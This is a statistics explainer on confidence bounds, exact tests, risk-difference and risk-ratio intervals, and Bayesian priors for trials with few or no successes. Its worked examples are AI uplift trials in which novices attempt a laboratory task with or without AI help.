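The dispute over exact intervals hardly matters for a single group with no events. In such groups of more than about 45 people, the Wilson interval is slightly wider than the exact one. For groups of 40 or more, Brown and colleagues recommend a simpler method, which adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. Its upper limit for 0 of 76 is 5.9%, higher than the Wilson or exact limit. Another interval they recommend set its upper limit too low when there were no events, so they replaced that limit with the exact Clopper–Pearson limit.

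The choice of interval matters more for one-sided bounds. Brown and colleagues note that the Wilson interval's errors at its two ends offset each other, so the interval can be accurate overall even when each end is off. For 0 events in 76, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 3.4%, but a true rate just above that would produce a group with no events about 7% of the time, not 5%, so the exact bound of 3.9% is the better choice.

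### One, two or three events

The same reasoning works when a group has a few events. If success is rare and the group is large, the number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of events, λ = np. The chance of seeing x events or fewer is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^x/x!)

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the largest plausible expected number of events, and dividing by n turns that into a rate. With no events, the equation is e^(−λ) = 0.05, which gives the rule of three again. With one event, it is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ is 4.74.

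| Events in the group | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval | One-sided bound for n = 76 | Exact binomial bound for n = 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 8.8/n | 10.2% | 9.9% |

For higher counts, λ is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(x + 1) degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The two-sided version uses the 97.5th percentile. As with the rule of three, the Poisson limits are slightly higher than the exact binomial ones, and the gap grows as events become more common.

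One success in the control group would raise its bound from 3.9% to 6.1%. As events accumulate, the ratio of the bound to the observed rate falls, from 4.7 after one event to 2.6 after three. For the invented AI group, with 3 successes out of 77, the exact one-sided bound is 9.8%.

Having limits for every count also avoids using different methods for different groups. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three is awkward to extend beyond zero, so people comparing several options may use it for those with no events and another method for the rest. In an uplift trial, that could mean reporting an upper bound on the control group's rate beside the AI group's observed rate.

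### When participants are not independent

Like the formula (1 − p)^n, all these limits require that one participant's result not affect another's. If it does, even an exact interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate as often as its confidence level implies.

The bound holds for the group's average success rate even if some participants are more likely to succeed than others, because the chance that everyone fails is at most (1 − average rate)^n. It may not hold if something makes participants succeed or fail together.

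**Repeated attempts** by the same person inflate the sample if they are counted as independent trials. Suppose each of 76 people tries a task ten times and nobody succeeds. Treating this as 760 independent trials would give a bound of 0.4%, roughly a tenth of the real one. But someone who has misunderstood a protocol will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a few people can always do the task and everyone else never can. The extra attempts then add no information about how many people are capable, so the bound on their share stays at 3.9%.

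In the 2025 trial, participants could submit up to four samples of each DNA construct a day for sequencing, but the main analysis rightly counted each person only once. The rate is therefore a person's chance of succeeding at least once in eight weeks, not the chance per attempt.

**Teams** reduce the sample for a similar reason. If 76 people work in 19 teams of four, the trial has 19 results. If no team succeeds, the upper bound is 14.6%, and it applies to the success rate of teams, not individuals.

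**Contact between participants** is harder to deal with because it may make their results only partly dependent on each other. Hong and colleagues had participants work alone, put the AI and control groups in separate rooms, blocked email and messaging apps, and prohibited posting on forums. People in the same group still shared laboratory space, so one could have copied another's technique, or a contaminated incubator could have ruined several people's cells.

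A standard, approximate correction for clustering divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. For clusters of four and a correlation of 0.1, 76 participants count as about 58, and the upper bound rises from 3.9% to about 5.0%. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a trial with no events, because when everyone fails, linked failures look the same as independent ones. They have to take a value from other studies or show the bound for several values.

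The AI system can also be a shared cause of failure. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. If everyone in an AI group gets the same bad advice from one model, the group's failures partly reflect a single flaw. A bound based on the number of participants is still valid for similar people using that model, but it may not hold for a model without the flaw. For a claim about AI models in general, the sample size is the number of models in the trial, however many people took part.

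## Comparing two groups when one or both have almost no events

Separate intervals for the two groups can't show whether AI made a difference, so the comparison needs its own test and interval. Suppose 5 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 0 of 76 without it. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates are 2.8% to 14.3% and 0% to 4.8%, which overlap, yet the difference between the groups is statistically significant by the usual tests.

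### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test starts by supposing that AI access makes no difference. If so, the three people who succeeded in the invented trial would have succeeded in either group, and only the random assignment put all three in the AI group. The first had a 77 in 153 chance of landing there. That left 76 AI places among the other 152 people for the second, and then 75 among 151 for the third:

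77/153 × 76/152 × 75/151 = 0.125

If AI has no effect and the groups are the same size, each success is about equally likely to occur in either group. When all k successes are in the AI group, the one-sided P value is therefore about (1/2)^k. Four successes against none give 0.062 and five give 0.030, so it takes at least five to reach the usual 5% threshold. Larger groups help only if they produce more successes, since 3 of 1,000 against 0 of 1,000 still gives 0.125.

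When both groups have successes, the chance that exactly j of the k successes fall in the AI group is

C(n₁, j) × C(n₀, k − j) / C(n₁ + n₀, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The one-sided P value adds up this probability for the observed j and every larger one. In the 2025 laboratory trial, nine people finished, four of them with AI, and adding the probabilities for four to nine gives 0.759.

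Fisher's test is cautious because a small total number of successes leaves few possible results. Three successes can split between the groups in only four ways, with one-sided P values of 0.125, 0.50, 0.88 and 1, so a trial with three successes cannot be significant at the 5% level. If the true success rate were 2% in both groups, the test at that level would wrongly report uplift in only about 0.4% of trials of this size. This caution also makes the test more likely to miss real effects. If nobody could succeed without AI and 5% of people could with it, the test would detect the difference only 34% of the time.

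### The mid-P adjustment

An ordinary P value includes the full probability of the observed result, plus the probability of anything more extreme. The mid-P value includes only half the probability of the observed result:

mid-P = P(more extreme) + ½ × P(observed)

In the invented trial, no result with three successes could be more extreme, so the mid-P value is half of 0.125, or 0.062. Four successes against none give a mid-P value of 0.031, so using mid-P lowers the number of successes needed for significance from five to four.

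The mid-P adjustment can determine whether a trial's result is significant at the 5% level. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009) describe a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest, in which 1 of 34 children survived for 24 hours on a high dose and 7 of 34 on the standard dose. The two-sided P value is 0.054 with Fisher's exact test and 0.030 with the mid-P adjustment.

The drawback is that mid-P no longer guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) describes a check of 3,125 combinations of group size and success rate, in which the rate typically stayed at or below 5% in 90–95% of cases. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) describes the violations as usually not serious. They are also unlikely to matter much when success is rare. If the true rate were 2% in both groups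 of the invented trial, mid-P would wrongly indicate uplift about 1.6% of the time.

### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Fisher's test treats the total of three successes as fixed. If researchers repeated the trial, though, they might see two successes or six. Unconditional tests allow for this, and they have many more possible results to work with. They take three steps:

1. Rank every possible pair of counts by how strongly it suggests uplift.
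2. Pick a true success rate shared by both groups, and add up the probabilities of the observed result and of every result ranked at least as high.
3. Repeat this for every possible shared rate. The largest total is the P value.

George Barnard proposed the general method, and software often labels any test of this kind "Barnard's test". The versions differ in how they rank the results. A common choice is the pooled Z statistic, which is the observed risk difference divided by its estimated standard error if AI had no effect:

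Z = (x₁/n₁ − x₀/n₀) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

Here r is the success rate in both groups combined. In the invented trial, r is 3/153 and Z is 1.74. If both groups have the same true success rate, the chance of at least three successes with AI and none without it is highest, at about 4.5%, when that rate is a little over 2%. Some other results, such as six successes with AI and one without, have an even higher Z, so they also count toward the P value. Including them raises the maximum chance to about 4.8%, so the P value is 0.048.

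Boschloo's test ranks results by their Fisher P value instead. Its P value is never higher than Fisher's, so it is always at least as powerful. For the invented trial it gives about 0.10. The largest total here comes from assuming that about half of the people in both groups succeed, which is far too high a rate for a trial where 150 of 153 failed. A refinement by Roger Berger and Dennis Boos searches only the rates that are compatible with the data, then adds a small penalty to the P value to keep the guarantee on false positives.

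The table compares three tests in a trial of 77 and 76 people, all at the one-sided 5% level.

| | Fisher | Fisher with mid-P | Unconditional, pooled Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P value for 3 against 0 | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| Successes needed against none | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| False positives if both true rates are 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Power if true rates are 5% with AI and 0% without | 34% | 54% | 75% |

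Published power calculations show similar gains. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) includes several cases with a control rate of 1%. The mid-P column below is for an unconditional test that ranks results by Fisher's mid-P value. Both unconditional tests use the Berger–Boos refinement.

| People per group | True rates | Fisher | Unconditional, mid-P ranking | Unconditional, pooled Z |
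|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% and 51% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 1% and 27% | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| 50 | 1% and 15% | 64% | 76% | 81% |

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this extra power is real. Fay and Hunsberger recount that Frank Yates defended fixing the total number of successes because that total carries very little information about which group did better. He also thought critics of Fisher's test relied too much on fixed thresholds such as 5%, when researchers could simply report the P value. Most of the statisticians who commented on his paper, including Barnard, agreed. Fay and Hunsberger recommend unconditional tests to researchers who want more power, and mid-P when a strict guarantee isn't vital.

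Missing real uplift is often the worse error in a safety trial, which favours using one of the more powerful tests. But researchers have to name the test before they see the data. Otherwise, a team with three successes against none could report either "significant" (0.048) or "not significant" (0.125), whichever it preferred. Readers who see a P value just under 0.05 for counts this small should check what Fisher's test gives.

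### Intervals for the risk difference

The P value doesn't show how large the uplift might be, so a report also needs an interval for the risk difference. When the control group has no events, the Wald interval again treats that group's true rate as exactly zero. For the invented trial, the interval is therefore −0.4 to 8.2 percentage points, the same as the Wald interval for the AI group alone.

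**Newcombe's interval** avoids this by combining the two groups' Wilson intervals. CBU statistics Wiki's *Improved confidence limits for comparing two independent binomial proportions* summarises the 1998 comparison in which Robert Newcombe recommended it over the Wald interval. Write d for the observed difference, and l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits in each group. The limits are then

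lower = d − √[(x₁/n₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − x₀/n₀)²]

upper = d + √[(u₁ − x₁/n₁)² + (x₀/n₀ − l₀)²]

The lower limit for the difference depends on how far the AI rate could plausibly fall and how far the control rate could plausibly rise. In the invented trial, the AI rate is 3.9% and its Wilson interval starts at 1.3%, a gap of 2.6 points. The control rate is 0% and its interval ends at 4.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. The square root of 2.6² + 4.8² is 5.5, so the lower limit is 3.9 − 5.5 = −1.6 points. Adding the gaps directly would make the limit too low, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

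For the upper limit, the true AI rate could be 6.9 points above the observed rate, and the true control rate can't be below the observed zero. The limit is therefore 3.9 + 6.9 = 10.8 points, the same as the upper limit for the AI group's own rate. Whenever the control group has no events, only the uncertainty in the AI group's rate affects the upper limit.

**The Miettinen–Nurminen interval** takes a different route, which is the two-group counterpart of how Wilson handles one group. It tests each candidate difference δ in turn:

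1. Find the pair of true rates that differ by exactly δ and make the observed counts most likely.
2. Use that pair, not the observed rates, to calculate the standard error of the difference.
3. Multiply the squared standard error by N/(N − 1), where N is the total number of people.
4. Keep δ in the interval if it is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed difference.

If the true difference in the invented trial were −1.0 points, the best-fitting rates would be about 2% with AI and 3% without it, and the standard error would be 2.5 points. This candidate value is 4.9 points below the observed difference of 3.9, which is almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, so it is the lower limit. The interval is about −1.0 to 10.9 points.

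The two methods usually agree this closely. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* compares five methods on antibiotic trials that tested whether one drug was no worse than another. The Miettinen–Nurminen interval was the most conservative in 65% of comparisons, but it and the Newcombe interval had the same median width, 13.6 percentage points. Both intervals supported a conclusion of "no worse" in 165 of 216 comparisons, while the Wald interval did so in 170.

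Newcombe's interval is easier to check by hand, which is a good reason to prefer it in a public report. It is also the default method for a difference in the Python library statsmodels, according to the library's *confint proportions 2indep*. R packages differ, so users need to check which interval theirs calculates. PSIAIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* notes that cardx offers only the Wald interval for a difference, while gsDesign offers score intervals with or without the N/(N − 1) adjustment. With 153 people that adjustment hardly matters, but two analysts could still get slightly different limits from the same counts.

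### A lower limit for an infinite risk ratio

When the control group has no events, the risk ratio has no finite estimate and no finite upper limit. The trial would almost certainly look the same whether the true control rate were one in a thousand or one in a billion. But the ratio does have a lower limit, because seeing events only in the AI group would be unlikely if AI had little or no effect.

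The calculation again takes the total number of successes as given. Write R for the true risk ratio. If the groups are equal in size and success is rare, each success comes from the AI group with probability R/(R + 1). For an AI system that doubles the success rate this is 2/3, so three successes would all fall in the AI group with probability (2/3)³, or 30%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the ratio at which this probability is 5%:

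[R/(R + 1)]^k = 0.05

which gives

R = 0.05^(1/k) / [1 − 0.05^(1/k)]

For three successes, 0.05^(1/3) is 0.368, so R is 0.368/0.632 = 0.58. Multiplying by 76/77 to allow for the slightly unequal groups still gives 0.58. The trial is therefore compatible with a system that cuts the success rate by about two-fifths or one that raises it a thousandfold.

| Successes with AI, against none without | One-sided Fisher P | Risk difference, 95% Newcombe interval | Risk ratio, one-sided 95% lower bound |
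|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 77 | 0.125 | −1.6 to 10.8 points | 0.58 |
| 4 of 77 | 0.062 | −0.6 to 12.6 points | 0.89 |
| 5 of 77 | 0.030 | 0.4 to 14.3 points | 1.20 |
| 6 of 77 | 0.015 | 1.4 to 16.0 points | 1.52 |

The bound rises above 1 at five successes, which is also when Fisher's test reaches 5%, because both calculations use the probability that chance would put every success in one group. Five successes still support only a modest claim. Showing that AI at least doubles the success rate requires eight successes in the AI group and none in the control group. Showing at least a tenfold increase would require 32, in groups large enough for 32 successes to still be rare.

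Developers sometimes state safety thresholds as a multiple, such as Anthropic's fivefold uplift. A small trial with no events in the control group can't show that uplift is below such a threshold, because the ratio has no upper confidence limit. The trial is also unlikely to show that uplift is above the threshold. A team that expects no events in its control group would do better to state its threshold in percentage points.

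A full report of the invented trial could read: "3 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 0 of 76 without it. The risk difference was 3.9 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval −1.6 to 10.8). The risk ratio could not be estimated, but its one-sided 95% lower bound was 0.58. The one-sided Fisher P value was 0.125." This wording keeps readers from taking the zero as proof that AI made an impossible task possible, or the non-significant P value as proof that AI had no effect.

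### When neither group has any events

A trial with no successes in either group contains no information about the risk ratio. Suppose the true rates are 0.1% with AI and 0.001% without it, a ratio of 100. About 93% of trials of this size would have no successes in either group. The same would be true if the rates were reversed, so no analysis of the zero counts could distinguish a ratio of 100 from a ratio of 1/100. Fay and Hunsberger therefore set the P value to 1 for any hypothesis about the ratio when neither group has a success, and Lydersen and colleagues likewise treat such a table as uninformative about association.

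When neither group has any successes, Fisher's test also gives a P value of 1, because zero successes can be divided between two groups in only one way. The P value would be 1 whether each group had five people or five thousand, so it is no evidence that AI is harmless.

The risk difference is more informative because neither true rate can be very high. Newcombe's lower limit is the control group's upper Wilson limit with a minus sign, and his upper limit is the AI group's upper Wilson limit. For 0 of 77 against 0 of 76 the interval runs from −4.8 to 4.8 points, and the Miettinen–Nurminen interval is the same after rounding. Unlike the P value, the interval depends on the size of the trial:

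| People per group, no events in either | 95% Newcombe interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −43 to 43 points |
| 30 | −11 to 11 points |
| 76 | −4.8 to 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | −0.4 to 0.4 points |

A simpler bound is enough if the only question is how much AI could help. The uplift in percentage points can't exceed the success rate with AI, so an upper bound on that rate is also an upper bound on uplift. With 0 successes out of 77 in the AI group, the exact one-sided 95% bound is 3.8%, so AI access raised the success rate by at most 3.8 points, at 95% confidence, whatever the control rate was. The same bound would hold without a control group, so a control group with no successes adds little to it.

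### The 2025 trial's published estimates

Both groups in the 2025 trial had a few successes, so Hong and colleagues could report every measure. They give results for everyone they randomized and separately for the 128 people who met the attendance requirement.

| | Everyone randomized | Met the attendance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with AI | 4 of 77 | 4 of 64 |
| Completed without AI | 5 of 76 | 5 of 64 |
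| Risk difference (95% Newcombe interval) | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | −1.6 points (−11.5 to 8.2) |
| Risk ratio (95% Koopman interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.80 (0.24 to 2.64) |
| One-sided Fisher P | 0.759 | 0.754 |

The estimates point to a slightly lower completion rate with AI access, but the intervals include effects large enough to matter in either direction. Among everyone randomized, AI access could have lowered the rate by up to 9.9 percentage points or raised it by up to 6.9. In relative terms, it could have cut the rate by up to three-quarters or multiplied it by up to 2.6.

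**The Koopman interval** applies the candidate-by-candidate approach to the risk ratio. For each candidate ratio R, it finds the pair of true rates with that ratio that makes the observed counts most likely, and compares the counts with those expected under that pair:

χ² = (x₁ − n₁p₁)² / [n₁p₁(1 − p₁)] + (x₀ − n₀p₀)² / [n₀p₀(1 − p₀)]

The interval includes every R for which χ² is at most 3.84 (1.96²). At R = 2.62, the best-fitting rates are 8.4% with AI and 3.2% without it. At those rates, we would expect about 6.4 successes with AI and 2.4 without. The trial had four with AI and five without, which gives a χ² of 3.84, so 2.62 is the interval's upper limit.

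Hong and colleagues call this a "score" interval in a figure caption and an "exact" interval in their statistical methods. It is a score interval, since the formula above reproduces their limits from the counts. The cutoff of 3.84 comes from a large-sample approximation, so the interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true ratio at least 95% of the time. Fay and Hunsberger list four meanings statisticians give to "exact", and an interval that relies on such an approximation doesn't fit the usual ones.

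The label "exact" matters because an interval with a stronger guarantee would be wider. Four of the nine people who finished had AI. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is 13.7% to 78.8%, which converts to risk ratios of about 0.16 to 3.7 by the same calculation as for an empty control group. A reader who took "exact" literally would think the trial had ruled out a threefold increase, but this interval includes one.

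Score intervals are still a large improvement on the older methods. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) found that the Wald interval for a difference and the standard logarithmic interval for a ratio do poorly unless samples are large. But when the control group has no events, the lower limit of the Koopman score interval for the ratio can seem too high. For 3 of 77 against 0 of 76, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval is about 0.79 by Koopman's method and 0.41 by the conditional method. With four successes against none, the Koopman limit is just above 1, although Fisher's one-sided P value is 0.062. The conditional bound is therefore the better choice for reporting the ratio in such a trial.

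### One-sided tests beside two-sided intervals

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5% level in their 2025 trial because they hypothesized that AI would help, but they reported two-sided 95% intervals. A high one-sided P value, such as the trial's 0.759, can mean either that AI had no effect or that it hindered participants. The P value for a test of hindrance is 0.49, so the trial provides little evidence for that either.

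The test and the intervals can disagree even when they use the same method, because the test allows 5% for error at one end and the intervals allow only 2.5%. With five successes against none, the one-sided Fisher P value of 0.030 counts as significant uplift. But the conditional two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio starts at 0.90, so it includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

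Researchers can make the interval match a one-sided 5% test by reporting a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end. For the 2025 trial, the 90% Newcombe interval for the risk difference is −8.3 to 5.4 points. A reader who only wants an upper bound on the uplift could then use 5.4 points, at one-sided 95% confidence, instead of the published 6.9. Researchers could also keep the 95% intervals and test at the one-sided 2.5% level. Under Fisher's test, this would raise the number of successes needed for significance from five to six when the other group has none.

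Matching the levels doesn't remove every disagreement, because a Fisher P value and a Newcombe or Koopman interval come from different calculations. R and SAS can produce the same problem without warning, since by default they calculate the two-sided Fisher P value in one way and the interval for the odds ratio in another. Even an interval derived from the same two-sided test can conflict with it. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of 7 of 262 against 30 of 494, where the P value is 0.04996, just under 0.05, but the matching 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.177 to 1.014, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

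Fay and Hunsberger recommend intervals with equal error at each end, paired with one-sided tests, because researchers nearly always want to know the direction of an effect. One such method, the melded interval, is designed to agree with the one-sided Fisher test. It combines the distributions behind the two groups' Clopper–Pearson limits, taking the less favourable one from each group. For the invented trial, it gives an interval for the risk difference of about −2.1 to 11.0 points, a little wider than Newcombe's. Its coverage held up in extensive numerical checks, but Fay and Hunsberger note that there is still no rigorous proof.

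## Continuity corrections, priors and evidence from other trials

The invented trial had 3 successes among 77 people with AI and 0 among 76 without it. These counts alone don't determine a risk ratio, so anyone who reports a finite one has added something to them, such as an arbitrary constant, results from an earlier trial or expert opinion. Readers need to know what the analyst added and how much the estimate depends on it.

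### Continuity corrections

A continuity correction is a small number added to the counts so that a ratio can be computed when one of them is zero. The usual choice is to add 0.5 to all four cells of the table, which also adds 1 to each group's size:

risk ratio = (3.5/78) / (0.5/77) = 6.9

Other corrections are just as easy to compute. The intervals below use the standard logarithmic method.

| Added to each cell | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
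|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.45 to 35 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.36 to 132 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 0.06 to about 16,500 |
| 0.01 | 297 | almost 0 to about 100 billion |

Nothing in the trial justifies choosing one row over another. The AI group's corrected rate is between about 4% and 5% in every row, while the control group's is the correction divided by about 77. The ratio of the two rates therefore depends more on the correction than on the data.

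Adding 0.5 to each cell is like adding one participant to each group who counts as half a success and half a failure, even though only 3 of the 153 real participants completed the task. When neither group has any events, the same correction gives a risk ratio of 0.99, with an interval from 0.02 to 49. Readers could easily mistake 0.99 for a finding of no effect, but the trial contains no information about the ratio.

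Adding 0.5 to each cell can also mislead when the groups differ in size. If 100 people work with AI and 50 without it, and nobody succeeds, this correction gives a risk ratio of 0.50, as if AI had halved the success rate. StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options* describes an alternative that makes each group's correction proportional to its size, with the two corrections summing to 1. The AI group would get 0.67 and the control group 0.33, giving a ratio of 1. But the alternative hardly changes the result of the invented trial, where the groups are almost equal and the ratio becomes 7.0.

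Many analysts use a correction without choosing to. Most software for combining trials adds 0.5 automatically when it finds a problematic zero, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence. They warn that this usually pulls a trial's estimate towards no difference and overstates its uncertainty. *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* compared results with and without this fixed correction and found that the odds ratio changed by a factor of 1.25 or more in about 30% of the meta-analyses.

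For a single uplift trial, a corrected ratio adds nothing to the raw counts and a lower bound on the ratio. If a chart or program needs a corrected ratio, the report should state the correction and show the result for at least one other correction value.

### Logistic regression and Firth's method

Researchers often use logistic regression so that they can adjust for differences between participants, such as earlier laboratory experience. In its simplest form the model is

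log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × (1 with AI, 0 without)

and e^β₁ is the odds ratio. The software looks for the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the observed results most likely. When the control group has no events, no such values exist. A true control rate of 1% would produce 0 successes among 76 people 47% of the time, a rate of 0.1% would do so 93% of the time, and a rate of 0.01% would do so 99% of the time. The fit keeps improving as the control rate approaches zero. With the AI group's rate held at 3 of 77, the odds ratio goes from 4 to 41 to 405 over those three steps, and it has no limit.

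When no control participant succeeds, a statistical program may print an odds ratio in the millions with an enormous standard error. The size of the odds ratio depends on the program's stopping rule, which ends the search for the best fit after a set number of steps or when the improvement becomes very small. Adding participants to the model doesn't help unless at least one of the new controls succeeds.

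The statistician David Firth proposed a method that reduces the bias of such estimates and, in this case, also makes them finite. It multiplies the likelihood by a penalty, the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data could pin down the coefficients. With two groups and no other variables, the penalty is proportional to

√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₀(1 − p₀)]

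This falls to zero as either rate approaches 0% or 100%, so the fit no longer improves for ever. The best estimate for each group becomes

(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

In this simple case, Firth's method therefore gives the same answer as adding 0.5 to every cell. The odds ratio for the invented trial is 7.2.

Unlike the ordinary correction, Firth's method still works when the model includes other variables and there is no single table to correct. It also gives a better interval, which contains every odds ratio whose penalised likelihood is close enough to the maximum. For the invented trial, this interval runs from about 0.7 to 970, which shows how little information the trial provides about the odds ratio.

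The penalty also raises the estimated control rate from 0% to 0.65%, and the average rate for all 153 people from 2.0% to 2.6%. Using the fitted model to predict the number of successful attackers would therefore overstate it by about a third. Firth's method is useful for adjusting a comparison, but the risk difference should come from the raw counts.

### Priors for a single rate

Bayesian analysis makes the added information explicit. The analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown rate that doesn't use the trial's data, and then updates it with the results. For a success rate p, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

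p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The probability of x successes and n − x failures is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying the two gives

p^(a + x − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1)

which is another beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has an average of (a + x) / (a + b + n). The prior thus works like a earlier successes and b earlier failures.

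With a and b both equal to 1, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the trial. After 0 successes among 76 people, the posterior probability that the true rate is above some value u is (1 − u)^77. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 3.8%. The exact confidence bound is almost the same because it uses 76 instead of 77. But only the Bayesian bound has the meaning most people want, which is that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3.8%, given the uniform prior.

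The Jeffreys prior is another common default, with a and b both equal to 0.5. It puts more probability near 0% and 100%, and the bound falls to 2.5%.

| Prior (a, b) | Average rate after 0 of 76 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 0.65% | 2.5% |
| Closer to zero (0.1, 0.1) | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| Centred on 5% (1, 19) | 1.0% | 3.1% |

All four rows use the same 76 failures. With no successes in the data, the average rate is close to a/n, so halving a roughly halves the expected number of successes per thousand attempts. The average varies tenfold across the first three priors, although people sometimes call all three "uninformative".

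A low bound can also be less reliable. If the true rate were just above 2.5%, about 15% of groups of 76 would have no successes, and the Jeffreys bound would be too low in each of them. If the true rate were just above 0.8%, the bound from the third prior would be too low in about 56% of trials. For a safety claim, the uniform prior is a reasonable default because its bound stays close to the exact one. Anyone who uses a lower bound should have to justify the prior with evidence.

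### A 94% probability beside a P value of 0.125

With a uniform prior for each group, the invented trial gives a 94% probability that AI raised the success rate. The one-sided Fisher P value for the same counts is 0.125, which isn't significant. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The P value is the chance that all three successes would fall in the AI group if AI made no difference, not the probability that AI made no difference. The 94% is the probability that the true rate is higher with AI, given these counts and priors.

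The two are more closely related than they look. The Bayesian probability that AI did *not* raise the rate is

(78 × 77 × 76 × 75) / (155 × 154 × 153 × 152) = 0.062

This is exactly the Fisher P value for a trial in which 4 of 78 people succeed with AI and 0 of 77 succeed without it. Using uniform priors therefore has the same effect as adding one success to the AI group and one failure to the control group before running Fisher's test, which is a large change when there are only three successes.

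The Jeffreys prior gives an even higher probability that AI helped, but the two priors disagree much more about how much it helped.

| Claim about the invented trial | Uniform priors | Jeffreys priors |
|---|---|---|
| AI raised the success rate | 94% | 97% |
| AI at least doubled it | 80% | 90% |
| AI raised it at least tenfold | 31% | 57% |

Switching from one prior to another that a textbook might treat as interchangeable nearly doubles the probability of a tenfold increase. That probability depends on how close to zero the control rate could be, which the trial can't show.

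The 94% depends on giving each group its own uniform prior, which assumes that the two rates are never exactly equal and that AI is as likely to hinder as to help. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that AI makes no difference, and uses uniform priors otherwise, would end with only a 16% probability that AI raised the rate. The counts raise the probability of no difference above 50% because success was rare in both groups, and under uniform priors two separate rates are less likely to both be very low than a single shared rate is.

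A report should state the prior behind any Bayesian probability it gives and show how the probability changes under at least one reasonable alternative prior. Hong and colleagues used "weakly informative" priors, which rule out only extreme values, in models that combined all five tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial. They checked that different models gave similar pooled estimates, but with so few events, the choice of priors should be checked in the same way.

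### Borrowing an earlier control group

A prior is easier to defend when it comes from real participants. People without AI have already attempted some of these tasks, and the next trial could count their results alongside those of its own control group. METR, an AI evaluation organisation that employs one of the 2025 trial's senior authors, argues that the trial helped establish a baseline for what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement.

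Suppose the invented trial had used the same task as the 2025 trial, where 5 of 76 people in the control group succeeded. Analysts can discount the earlier results by multiplying both the successes and the failures by a weight between 0 and 1, then add them to the uniform prior. A weight of 0.2 turns 5 of 76 into 1 success among about 15 people. The table shows how the weight affects the conclusion, with the AI group's results unchanged.

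| Weight on the 2025 controls | People borrowed | Average control rate | Probability that AI raised the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 2.1% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 2.8% | 79% |
| 1 | 76 | 3.9% | 64% |

Giving the earlier control group full weight removes most of the apparent uplift. This would be correct if the two control groups had the same true success rate, but a serious mistake if the new task were harder. The trial provides little evidence about which is the case. One earlier control group is not enough to estimate how much success rates vary between trials, so researchers have to choose the weight by judgement. They should fix it before they see the data and also report the result with a weight of zero.

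Borrowing control participants from an earlier trial also weakens the main advantage of randomization, because nobody randomly assigned people between the old control group and the new AI group. A later team might recruit people older than the mostly undergraduate participants of 2025, or give them more time. Even an identical protocol might produce different results a few years later, as online guides improve and control participants bring habits they learned from chatbots.

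Adding even a few people who did a different task to the control group can greatly distort the result. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people without AI completed all the steps of a much easier protocol. If just those five people were added to the invented trial's control group at full weight, the probability that AI raised the success rate would fall from 94% to 53%. Because successes are so scarce, the three successes at the easier task would affect the result more than the 76 failures at the right task.

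Borrowing an estimate of AI's effect is even riskier. In an online study, Zhang and colleagues reported a ratio of 4.16, probably an odds ratio, for accuracy on biology questions. If a team had used this estimate as a prior for the odds ratio in the 2025 trial, the estimate's narrow interval would have given the online study about eight times as much weight as the laboratory results. The combined odds ratio would have been about 3.5, with an interval from 2.2 to 5.4. The team would then have reported a clear uplift from a laboratory trial in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

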